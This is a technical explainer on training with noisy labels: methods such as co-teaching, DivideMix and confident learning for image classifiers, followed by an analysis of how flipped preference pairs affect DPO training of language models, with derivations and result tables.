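Suppose there are two classes, a dog is mislabelled as a cat, and the network's early prediction is 90% "dog". If the network keeps that prediction, p·t is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The ordinary loss is 2.30, and with λ = 2 the extra term is −3.43, for a total of −1.13. If the network switches to 90% "cat", the ordinary loss falls to 0.11, but p·t falls to 0.18 and the total rises to −0.29, so memorising the wrong label increases the total loss.

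With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, this method raised accuracy from 81.9% to about 89%. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels changed to a similar class, accuracy rose more, from 42.7% to 73.3%. The method relies on the early predictions being mostly right, because it preserves early mistakes as strongly as correct predictions.

### Co-teaching: two networks choose examples for each other

If a network learns correct labels first, examples with wrong labels have higher losses early in training. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses.

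A single network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. Once it has trained on a wrong label, that label's loss falls, so the network is more likely to select it again. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, therefore trained two networks with different random starting points. For each batch of 128 examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
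2. Each picks the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network then trains on the examples that the other one picked.

Both networks use nearly all the examples at first, when they are unlikely to memorise labels. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share they drop rises to the noise rate. At 20% noise, each then picks 102 of the 128 examples. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The middle column shows a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, in which one network selects its own examples.

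| Noise | Plain training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% uniform | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, each class mislabelled as one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The second network helps most in the last row, where the errors follow a pattern. Forward correction, the method based on a transition matrix, did better than co-teaching at 20% uniform noise, with about 85% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.6% in the last row because its matrix was badly estimated.

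Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known, and the results depend heavily on it. In a test on handwritten digits with 45% patterned noise, dropping 22.5% of each batch gave an accuracy of 66.7%, dropping 45% gave 87.6%, dropping 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping about 68% gave 69.5%. A developer who has only a rough idea of the noise rate could easily drop too much or too little of each batch.

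### DivideMix: keep the picture, discard the label

Dropping an example throws away a good picture along with its bad label. DivideMix keeps the picture and treats it as unlabelled, and it doesn't need to know the noise rate. It also uses two networks:

1. Both networks train briefly on all the data, for ten passes on CIFAR-10.
2. Each network computes its loss on every example. An algorithm fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses, one for low values and one for high values, and calculates the probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve.
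3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose theirs. Each network trains on the division that the other one produced.
4. Where an example keeps its label, the method blends the label with the network's own prediction, giving the label a weight of w. Where it has lost its label, the average prediction of the two networks takes its place.
5. The networks train on blends of two pictures and their labels, a technique called mixup, which makes individual pictures harder to memorise.

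Suppose a picture has the label "cat", w is 0.7, and the network predicts 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% fish. The new label is about 72% cat, 27% dog and 1% fish. A further step exaggerates the differences and raises "cat" to about 88%.

The table shows test accuracy. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last ten passes. The best figure somewhat overstates accuracy, because it is selected using the test set.

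| Data and noise | Plain, best | Plain, final | Mixup alone, final | DivideMix, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 86.8% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 79.4% | 57.9% | 77.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 62.9% | 26.1% | 46.7% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to similar classes | 85.0% | 72.3% | – | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 46.7% | 37.3% | 46.6% | 74.2% |

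At 20% noise, mixup alone provides most of the improvement that specialised methods achieve over plain training, although it does not detect wrong labels. Comparing a specialised method only with plain training therefore exaggerates the benefit of detecting them. At 50% and 80% noise, mixup alone falls far short of the specialised methods.

### Confident learning: counting errors with held-out predictions

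Once a network has memorised an example's label, the training loss on that example is little help in judging whether the label is correct. *Confident Learning* (2019) therefore uses predictions from models that were not trained on the example. A developer splits the data into, say, four parts and trains four models, each on three of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels in the part left out of its training.

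The next step is to set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the models give to pictures labelled as dogs. If this is 70%, a picture labelled "cat" counts as a mislabelled dog when a model gives it a 75% probability of "dog", but not when the probability is 60%. Counting these cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which classes people confuse, along with a list of suspect labels. The method found errors in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and MNIST, and it is the algorithm used for the estimate that 3.3% of labels in test sets are wrong.

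*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that the extra training takes a lot of computation and that the method needs well-calibrated probabilities, which models trained on noisy labels tend not to produce. The labels the method flags may also differ from the errors people would pick out, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found on CIFAR-10.

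Held-out predictions also offer little protection against systematic errors, because all four models can learn the same confusion. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often confident learning ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 97% across eleven datasets with human, web or uniform noise, but the result was only 69% when they moved 40% of CIFAR-100's labels to a similar class.

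### What changes with human errors

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures, creating CIFAR-10N, a benchmark with real mistakes. Three people labelled each picture, and the original labels served as the truth. A single worker was wrong on about 18% of the pictures, and the majority vote was wrong on 9.0%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on at most 8.3%, so some pictures must have been hard for everyone. The deliberately difficult "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, one worker chose among 100 classes for each picture, and 40.2% of the labels were also wrong.

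The workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They often swapped trucks and cars, for example, and about 20% of the snakes and worms in CIFAR-100N have each other's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. More data of this kind would not help a network that learns the most common label.

The accuracies below come from *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026). The last column is for their own method, TRACE, combined with ANNE (2025).

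| Labels | Wrong | Plain training | DivideMix | ANNE with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2% | 83.8% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 67.7% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 47.8% | 55.2% | 66.6% |

The last column shows most reliably how much harder human errors are to handle than uniform noise. With 50% uniform noise, ANNE with TRACE reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on CIFAR-100. It scored 3 and 12 points lower on the human labels, even though fewer of them were wrong. The scores for older methods are less reliable because Fan and Li re-ran some of those methods. In their results, co-teaching does worse than plain training on the "worst" labels (62.3%), which may be due more to the settings than to the method.

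Human errors are harder to find because they often follow patterns too. If many boxy trucks are labelled "car", their pushes add up as those of correct labels do, and the network learns early that boxy trucks are cars. Small-loss selection then accepts these labels because their loss is low. Artificial noise that follows a pattern has a similar effect. In one DivideMix experiment, labels were moved to similar classes in only half of the classes, which made about 20% of all labels wrong. Final accuracy was still lower than with 50% uniform noise (92.1% against 94.4%). During the first passes, the network fitted the errors so quickly that most losses were close to zero, and the two bell curves could not separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li, Socher and Hoi had to add a penalty on confident predictions to make the division work.

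Replacing suspicious labels with the network's own predictions can also fail, because the network learned from the same errors. Among the CIFAR-100N examples that one such method rated as most probably clean, Fan and Li found that the network's proposed label matched the recorded one 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time. DivideMix and similar methods also give the network's prediction more weight when they trust the recorded label less, although both may be wrong. TRACE judges the two separately, which improved ANNE by about half a point on the human labels, so it solves at most a small part of the problem.

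### Hard examples that look like errors

A correctly labelled photo of a dog from behind may have as high a loss as a photo of a cat labelled "dog". Fang and colleagues warn that a threshold on this kind of score discards informative hard examples along with the errors. Small-loss selection tends to keep easy examples, and Liu and colleagues note that these produce only small updates to the model, which slows learning.

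The trade-off is worst when errors are rare. Suppose that in a set of 10,000 pictures, every mislabelled picture has a high loss, and so does one in ten of the correctly labelled ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the high-loss group contains 1,000 errors and 900 correct examples. If only 2% are wrong, it contains 200 errors and 980 correct examples, so discarding the group removes about five correct examples for every error. Those correct examples are also likely to be the unusual cases that the training set has too few of.

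In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that early predictions are unreliable for "hard-but-clean" and "easy-but-noisy" examples, and that using these predictions to correct labels can add errors. Their method waits until the loss has settled, then changes labels gradually. It removed about a quarter of the errors on average, so a dataset that started with 20% of its labels wrong would still have about 15% wrong.

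Other methods use the network's internal features as well as the loss. Fang and colleagues check whether an example's nearest neighbours share its label and how far the example is from the centre of its cluster. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, extend selection by features to data that combine, for instance, pictures and text, because the most useful features differ from class to class. However, Fang and colleagues tested only uniform noise, and Zou and Xia assume in their proofs that errors depend only on the true class. Annotators who make most of their mistakes on hard examples produce neither kind of noise.

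### Finding and counting errors in a pretrained model

Most developers now fine-tune a model that has already learned general features from a large dataset. Such a model fits the correct labels very quickly, which makes the early phase even more useful. Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 passes through the data. After two passes, simply counting the training examples on which the model disagreed with the label gave a good estimate of the noise rate. After 40 passes, the model had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, and the count was close to zero:

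| Labels | Actually wrong | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes | Label-swap audit after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
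| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

(The error rates differ slightly from the published ones because the researchers checked a random sample of 5,000 pictures.) Counting disagreements can overestimate the number of wrong labels. The experiment treats all the original CIFAR-100 labels as correct, but the model disagreed with 8.8% of them after two passes, presumably because those pictures are hard. The close match on CIFAR-100N may therefore come from false alarms that happen to balance missed errors.

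The last column is for a method that Li, Fan and colleagues designed for models that have already memorised their wrong labels. It takes the gradient of each example, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. The method ignores the signs and divides each number by the total, so that only the proportions remain. Memorising a label makes the gradient much smaller, but the division cancels this out. For example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.002, 0.006, 0.002) both become (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

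The method then averages the proportions over all examples with the same label. A cat labelled "dog" fits the "dog" average poorly, because its features are those of a cat. The method finds the class whose average is closest, which is often "cat", and recalculates the proportions as if that were the label. If the new proportions fit that class's average better than the old proportions fitted the "dog" average, the method flags the example.

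On CIFAR-10N's "worst" labels, this score ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 96.5% of the time after 40 passes, compared with 75.7% for the loss. The loss alone reached 98.0% after two passes, so the new method adds little for anyone who still has an early copy of the model. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of food photographs, at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong on average. But the audit misses many errors, particularly plausible ones, so its count is best read as a minimum. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated kind of thing but only 28% of those that named a similar one.

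It was also much less accurate on text. In nine tests with language models, it ranked wrong labels above right ones only 72% of the time on average, though scores such as the loss did little better than guessing, at 53–58%.

### Do specialised methods still beat careful fine-tuning?

Specialised methods are clearly more accurate for networks trained from scratch on very noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, DivideMix had 94.4% accuracy at the end of training, while plain training peaked at 79.4% and mixup at 87.1%.

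The answer is less certain for pretrained models. On Clothing1M, the million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, all the methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Plain training reached about 69% accuracy, early-learning regularisation 72.9% and DivideMix 74.8%. These are useful gains, but the 69% came from an earlier paper and may not be the best that careful fine-tuning could achieve. Patrini and colleagues also did about as well with a small set of clean labels.

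Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their models without the flagged examples, which raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47 points at 60% uniform noise. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference. But they compared the retrained models with ones trained for the full 40 passes, well beyond the point where test accuracy peaks. Stopping after a few passes would have avoided some of the damage without any special method, so the advantage over careful fine-tuning is probably smaller, and these experiments don't show how much would remain. A sensible baseline for any new method is therefore a pretrained model with ordinary augmentation and early stopping. The examples whose labels differ from its predictions after a pass or two also give the developer a first list to recheck.

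## What does a flipped preference pair do to a language model trained with DPO?

A mislabelled photo of a dog produces a larger gradient once a classifier has learned what dogs look like. DPO also uses a logistic loss, so a flipped pair produces a larger gradient once the language model has learned which response is better.

### How hard one pair pushes

DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(m), and training changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction lowers it. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms in the margin are constants and drop out of the derivative. By the chain rule,

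gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)],

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. Each training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the recorded chosen answer up and the recorded rejected answer down. The strength of the push depends on the weight σ(−m):

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Policy's view of the pair |
|---|---|---|
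| −4 | 0.982 | Strongly contradicts the label |
| −2 | 0.881 | Contradicts the label |
| 0 | 0.500 | No change from the reference model |
| 2 | 0.119 | Agrees with the label |
| 4 | 0.018 | Strongly agrees |

A pair at m = −2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a pair at m = 2 (0.881/0.119). For margins of −4 and 4, the ratio is 55. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight can make the model degenerate. If the labels are right, the weight directs training to the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. But a flipped pair has a negative margin exactly when the policy has learned the correct preference. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore call this weighting risky when labels may be wrong.

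Margins of this size are easy to reach. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means the two log-ratios differ by 20. If each answer has 200 tokens, the policy can reach this by making every token of one answer about 5% more probable and every token of the other about 5% less probable.

At the start of training all margins are 0 and all weights are one half, so a flipped pair cancels a correct record of the same pair. If 20% of a group of similar pairs are flipped, the group's net gradient points the same way as with correct labels but is only 60% as strong. As with the mislabelled dogs, the correct and flipped pairs cancel out once the policy gives the correct preference a probability of 80%, a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. After that, the policy can lower the loss further only by memorising individual pairs.

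The effect of a flipped pair on the policy depends on how the two answers differ. "About two minutes" and "About ten minutes" begin with the same word, so the updates to the probability of "About" cancel and most of the effect falls on "two" and "ten". Two long answers may also differ in tone, length and layout. If such a pair is flipped, training moves the policy towards the worse answer's tone, length and layout too.

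### Why a single vote looks like certainty

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that this makes DPO prone to overfitting, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives a short version of the argument. If the only label prefers A to B, then A has won 100% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite score gap gives a 100% chance of winning. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling however large the margin m becomes, from 0.127 at m = 2 to 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10.

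A larger β does not prevent this. It reduces the change in probabilities that a given margin requires, but the ratio between the two answers' probabilities still grows without limit if the margin does. A separate reward model usually gives finite scores, which the penalty for leaving the reference model can balance. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO lacks this restraint because it has no separate reward model, so it may end up with a policy that always gives the same answer.

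On a flipped pair, the same process keeps strengthening the policy's preference for the worse answer. Votes recorded without error can have the same effect, because at a true margin of 2, a single vote goes to the worse answer 12% of the time. With 20% of votes flipped, this rises to 27%, and a policy that fitted every vote perfectly would prefer the worse answer with probability 1 on that share of these pairs.

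The argument describes the end point of training if it ran for long enough and the policy could fit each pair separately. Real training stops early, often after one or two passes through the data. The policy also uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on many sensible cooking times makes it less likely to learn a two-minute egg from a flipped pair. The danger is greatest with many passes over a small dataset.

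IPO's squared loss, which Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, sets a fixed, finite target for the margin. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. Results with language models are less clear. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), training on HH-RLHF with either method substantially reduced scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. An additional penalty for departing from the reference model prevented much of this decline. The experiment measured forgetting and did not vary the number of wrong labels, but it shows that a finite target margin does not by itself keep a policy close to its starting point.

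### How uniform flips shrink the margins

When every pair has many votes, minimising DPO's loss no longer pushes margins to infinity. The loss is lowest when σ(m), where m is the margin, equals the share of votes that the better answer wins. Under uniform noise, that share is q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, as given earlier, so the fitted margin is log(q / (1 − q)).

If the true margin is 2 and the noise rate is 20%, the better answer wins p = σ(2) = 88.1% of clean votes and q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 72.8% of noisy ones. The fitted margin is then log(0.728 / 0.272), or about 0.99, which is about half the true margin. Even the best answer cannot win more than 80% of the noisy votes, so if the policy fits each pair separately, the fitted margin cannot exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4.

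| True margin | Fitted at 10% noise | Fitted at 20% noise | Fitted at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The better answer keeps a positive margin in every cell, so a model that only has to pick the better answer still does so. Liang and colleagues prove the same formula and conclude that DPO is "not noise-tolerant", by which they mean that noise changes the fitted probabilities but not which answer has the higher one.

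Flipped labels shrink large margins the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, a small margin shrinks to about 60% of its true size, but a margin of 8 shrinks to 17%. Suppose a safe answer beats a dangerous one by 8, and a clear explanation beats a clumsy one by 2. The first margin is four times the second, but after training on the noisy labels it is only 1.4 times the second. A policy trading clarity against safety would then give safety too little weight.

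The effect of this shrinkage on the text depends on β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and the true margin is 2. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the better answer fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1. With β = 0.1, they fall from about 485 million:1 to about 19,000:1, which makes no practical difference for this pair. In both cases, the noise acts much like a larger β, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model than the developer intended.

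With limited data, noise also makes the estimates less accurate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated preferences that depend on a weighted sum of features, with 10–40% of the labels flipped at random. A loss that corrects for the average flip rate reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41. But the angle between the estimated and true weights stayed at 22 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for correct labels. The correction restored the size of the margins but could not recover the information lost to noise. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle was 34 degrees with or without the correction.

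### Three answers whose margins no longer add up

Noise also stops the margins between answers from adding up. Suppose that answers A, B and C to the same prompt have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by the sum, 4. Flipping each label with 20% probability changes the margins implied by the votes to 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two now add up to 1.97, not 1.32, so no set of scores can match all three.

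DPO has to choose a single set of scores anyway, because its margin between A and C is always the sum of the other two. The last column shows the best compromise if people compare all three pairs equally often:

| Pair | True margin | Margin implied by the noisy votes | DPO's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| B against C | 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| A against C | 4 | 1.32 | 1.58 |

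The compromise makes the two small differences smaller than the votes imply, and the large one larger. Its difference between A and C even exceeds log 4, so that limit does not hold when several pairs share an answer. The clean votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the noisy ones do not. A poor fit therefore doesn't show that people's tastes are inconsistent, since random slips alone can cause it.

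Uniform noise does not change the order of the answers if people compare every pair equally often. The fitted order is then that of the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, and the noise moves every average towards one half without reordering them. But the order can change if some pairs are never compared. Suppose answers P, Q, R and S have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and people compare only P with S, Q with R, and R with S. At 20% noise, P's lead over S shrinks from 5 to 1.36. Q's lead over R and R's lead over S each shrink from 2 to about 0.99, which puts Q 1.97 ahead of S. DPO would therefore rank Q above P, although P is better, and more votes on the same pairs would not correct this.

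If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, no two comparisons share an answer, so this conflict cannot arise directly. It could still arise between kinds of answer, because a network that learns general features effectively compares these kinds across prompts.

### Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments

In 2024, Gao and colleagues published an early systematic measurement of how noise affects the text a DPO-trained model writes. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the design is still useful because they controlled the noise rate exactly. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preferences to serve as a gold reward model. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model that they had already trained to summarise Reddit posts or to reply helpfully in a dialogue. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They took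 the gold reward model's preference in each pair as the correct label.

They then added one of three types of noise. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise chooses the preferred answer with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score gap divided by a temperature. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score and picks the higher result, as an inaccurate reward model might. The last two mostly affect pairs with similar scores.

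The temperatures show how much of this "noise" could come from ordinary variation in people's choices. On the summaries, a temperature of 0.9 made 20% of the labels disagree with the gold reward model, and 1.25 made 25% disagree. Annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, at a temperature of 1, would have a measured noise rate of just over 20% without making any mistakes. On the dialogues, the rate would be almost 30%.

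After DPO training with β = 0.5, the gold reward model compared the policy's answers with those of the starting model. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times at noise rates up to 50%:

| Noise rate | Effect on the win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each additional 10 points of noise cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Each additional 10 points of noise cost 20–30 points |
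| 45% | Still above 50%, so training helped |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training did harm |

The abstract reports that a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and later papers, including *ROPO*, often repeat this figure. It applies only when more than 40% of the labels are already wrong. The win rate falls faster at high noise, as one would expect from the rule of thumb that the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. Going from 10% to 20% noise makes the labels worth a little over half as much, whereas going from 40% to 45% makes them worth a quarter as much. At 50% the labels contain no information, but training still moves the policy away from a reasonable starting point.

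The three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal answers should matter less than confusing a good answer with a bad one. The use of win rate may partly explain the result, since it counts a narrow win as much as a clear one. All three types leave the better answer with a majority of the votes on every pair, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when annotators share a bias that gives the worse answer the majority.

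Gao and colleagues tried two ways of making the policy less sensitive to individual labels. A larger β did not generally help and sometimes made the results worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made them worse. Both results make sense if noise mainly weakens the training signal, because making the policy less sensitive to labels weakens that signal further.

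Filtering out close pairs worked better, though only for some types of noise. Gao and colleagues used the gold scores to calculate the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer would be preferred, and dropped pairs for which it fell below a threshold. A threshold of 80%, or a score gap of log 4, consistently improved the results for stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random noise, which is as likely to flip clear pairs as close ones, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made the results worse for every type of noise.

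These results for filtering are optimistic. A developer who had the gold scores could correct the labels instead of filtering, and one without them would have to use an ordinary reward model, which would get some of the gaps wrong. The gold reward model was also the judge, so the filter and the evaluation used the same measure of quality.

### Why well-separated data tolerate more noise

Im and Li offer an explanation for this tolerance. They study how often a model picks the better of two answers on new pairs. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and related losses on a simple task with two types of prompt and two one-word answers, where each type has a different right answer. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere, and the points for each type cluster around a central direction.

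If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, and there are enough examples, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero until the noise rate ε is close to 50%. The gap between 50% and the noise rate at which errors start to rise shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples, so going from 200 to 2,000 examples makes it about 2.6 times smaller. Looser clusters need more examples, and the number needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in ordinary classification. As the noise rate approaches 50%, accuracy falls towards 50% almost linearly.

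In the first training step, random flips weaken the average push from each cluster without changing its direction. By chance, some examples with unusual positions get the wrong label, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two clusters. If the gap between the clusters is wide, a small tilt does not put any examples on the wrong side.

The theorem covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It is therefore compatible with Azar and colleagues' argument, which concerns the end of training. Im and Li derive corresponding results for stochastic noise, which they call "uncertain" data, after converting it into an equivalent noise rate. They also expect the theorem to hold when each example has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ε. This seems too hopeful if the flip probability depends on the example's position.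 Angluin and Laird's example of two types of traveller shows that a wrong rule can then fit the labels better than the correct one, even when the average noise rate is below one half.

Im and Li tested the predictions on data that Anthropic created to measure models' traits. One set concerns a "desire to remove safety precautions", and its two kinds of prompt are close together in the model's representation. The other concerns willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties who cannot communicate, and its two kinds are further apart. They trained all the parameters of three Llama models for two passes, at noise rates from 0% to 50%, and averaged ten runs. Separation here is the distance between the average representations of the two kinds of prompt:

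| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy stayed high up to a larger noise rate on the well-separated data and then dropped steeply, while on the poorly separated data it declined steadily from a much lower noise rate. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust on both sets and the 3B model the least, in line with their separation. However, three models are too few to rule out size or prior training as the cause. More separation made little difference beyond a certain point.

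Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-aware method if the separation is low. The check takes little compute, but their tasks are much easier than those in most preference data. Deciding whether a statement fits a trait is close to ordinary classification, whereas two helpful answers to the same question can differ in many small ways.

### Is 10% of flipped pairs harmful?

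Gao and colleagues found modest losses below 30% noise, and Im and Li found almost none on well-separated data. But when Liang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels for Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate fell by almost 15 points. The table compares their results with two experiments from 2026, one from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* and one from *Learning Where It Matters*, by Cho, Kim and Kim. All figures are for ordinary DPO, and the percentages in the headings are for added flips.

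| Model and data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, Reddit summaries (Liang and colleagues) | Win rate against the starting model | 73.2 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF (Liang and colleagues) | Win rate against the starting model | 58.3 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, UltraFeedback (*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*) | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
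| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF (Cho, Kim and Kim) | Accuracy on test pairs | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |

The second row comes from the same paper as the first but shows no large drop. On HH-RLHF, the model did slightly better with 10% flips than without. Liang and colleagues point out that they had already trained the starting model for this task on the chosen replies, so it had little left to learn from DPO. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also trained their dialogue model on the chosen replies first, and noise still reduced its win rate. The HH-RLHF labels may also have been so noisy to begin with that the model learned little from them during DPO. It won only 58% of comparisons without added flips, so its win rate had little room to fall.

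Differences between training runs probably account for part of the drop on the summaries. Liang and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. In the same table, a version of IPO with smoothed labels rises from 52.9% to 71.9% when 10% of the labels are flipped. Wrong labels can't plausibly have improved it by 19 points, so chance or the training settings must be able to change these results substantially. The decline from 73% to 47% over the whole range of flipped labels is more convincing than the change between 0% and 10% flipped.

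Comparing a policy with a weak starting model can also make the damage from flipped labels look smaller than comparing it directly with a policy trained on unflipped labels. The Qwen policy trained with 10% flips wins 45.9% of comparisons with its unflipped counterpart, about 4 points below an even split. If that counterpart beat a weak starting model 90% of the time and wins followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy trained on flipped labels would beat the same starting model 88.4% of the time, a loss of less than 2 points.

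Flipped training pairs affect accuracy on test pairs even less, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and uniform flips shrink margins without reversing them when data are plentiful. In the last row, accuracy is almost unchanged with up to 20% of pairs flipped. Nobody judged the policy's answers in that test, so the flips may still have affected its writing.

Most of these experiments also add flips to labels that already contain errors. Cho, Ahn and Yun found that an independent reward model's ranking differed from the label for 22.9% of a sample of unmodified UltraFeedback pairs, though some of those differences must be the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues avoided existing label errors by defining the gold reward model's choices as correct.

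The Qwen experiment gives the best estimate for random flips, because it repeats each setting with three random seeds and compares the policies directly. The loss is about 4 points at 10% flips and 15 points at 30%, which is unlikely to be chance because the standard deviations are at most 1.8 points. Cho, Kim and Kim also found a loss in a larger model, Mistral-7B, which they trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced its score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 32.1% to 25.1%, while scores without flips ranged only from 30.4% to 33.0% across four seeds.

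Flips that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. In a second test on Pythia, Cho, Kim and Kim chose which pairs to flip by the length of the answers, so that the labels favoured shorter ones. With 10% of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 51.7%, which is lower than when 40% were flipped at random. The 10% result may be unusually low, since accuracy was 54.3% at both 20% and 30%, but all three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. *When Human Preferences Flip* also reports that DPO deteriorates rapidly when the chance of a flip depends on the pair. If annotators share a preference for short or long answers, a developer therefore can't assume that the effects will be as mild as those of random noise.

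## What do wrong labels do when training passes through a reward model?

In DPO, a flipped pair directly changes the probabilities of its own two answers. With a separate reward model, the policy never trains on the pair, so a wrong label harms the policy only by distorting the scores of answers it writes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe the worst case, in which the reward model memorises wrong labels and the policy amplifies the errors. How likely this is depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

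### Random errors and a taste for length

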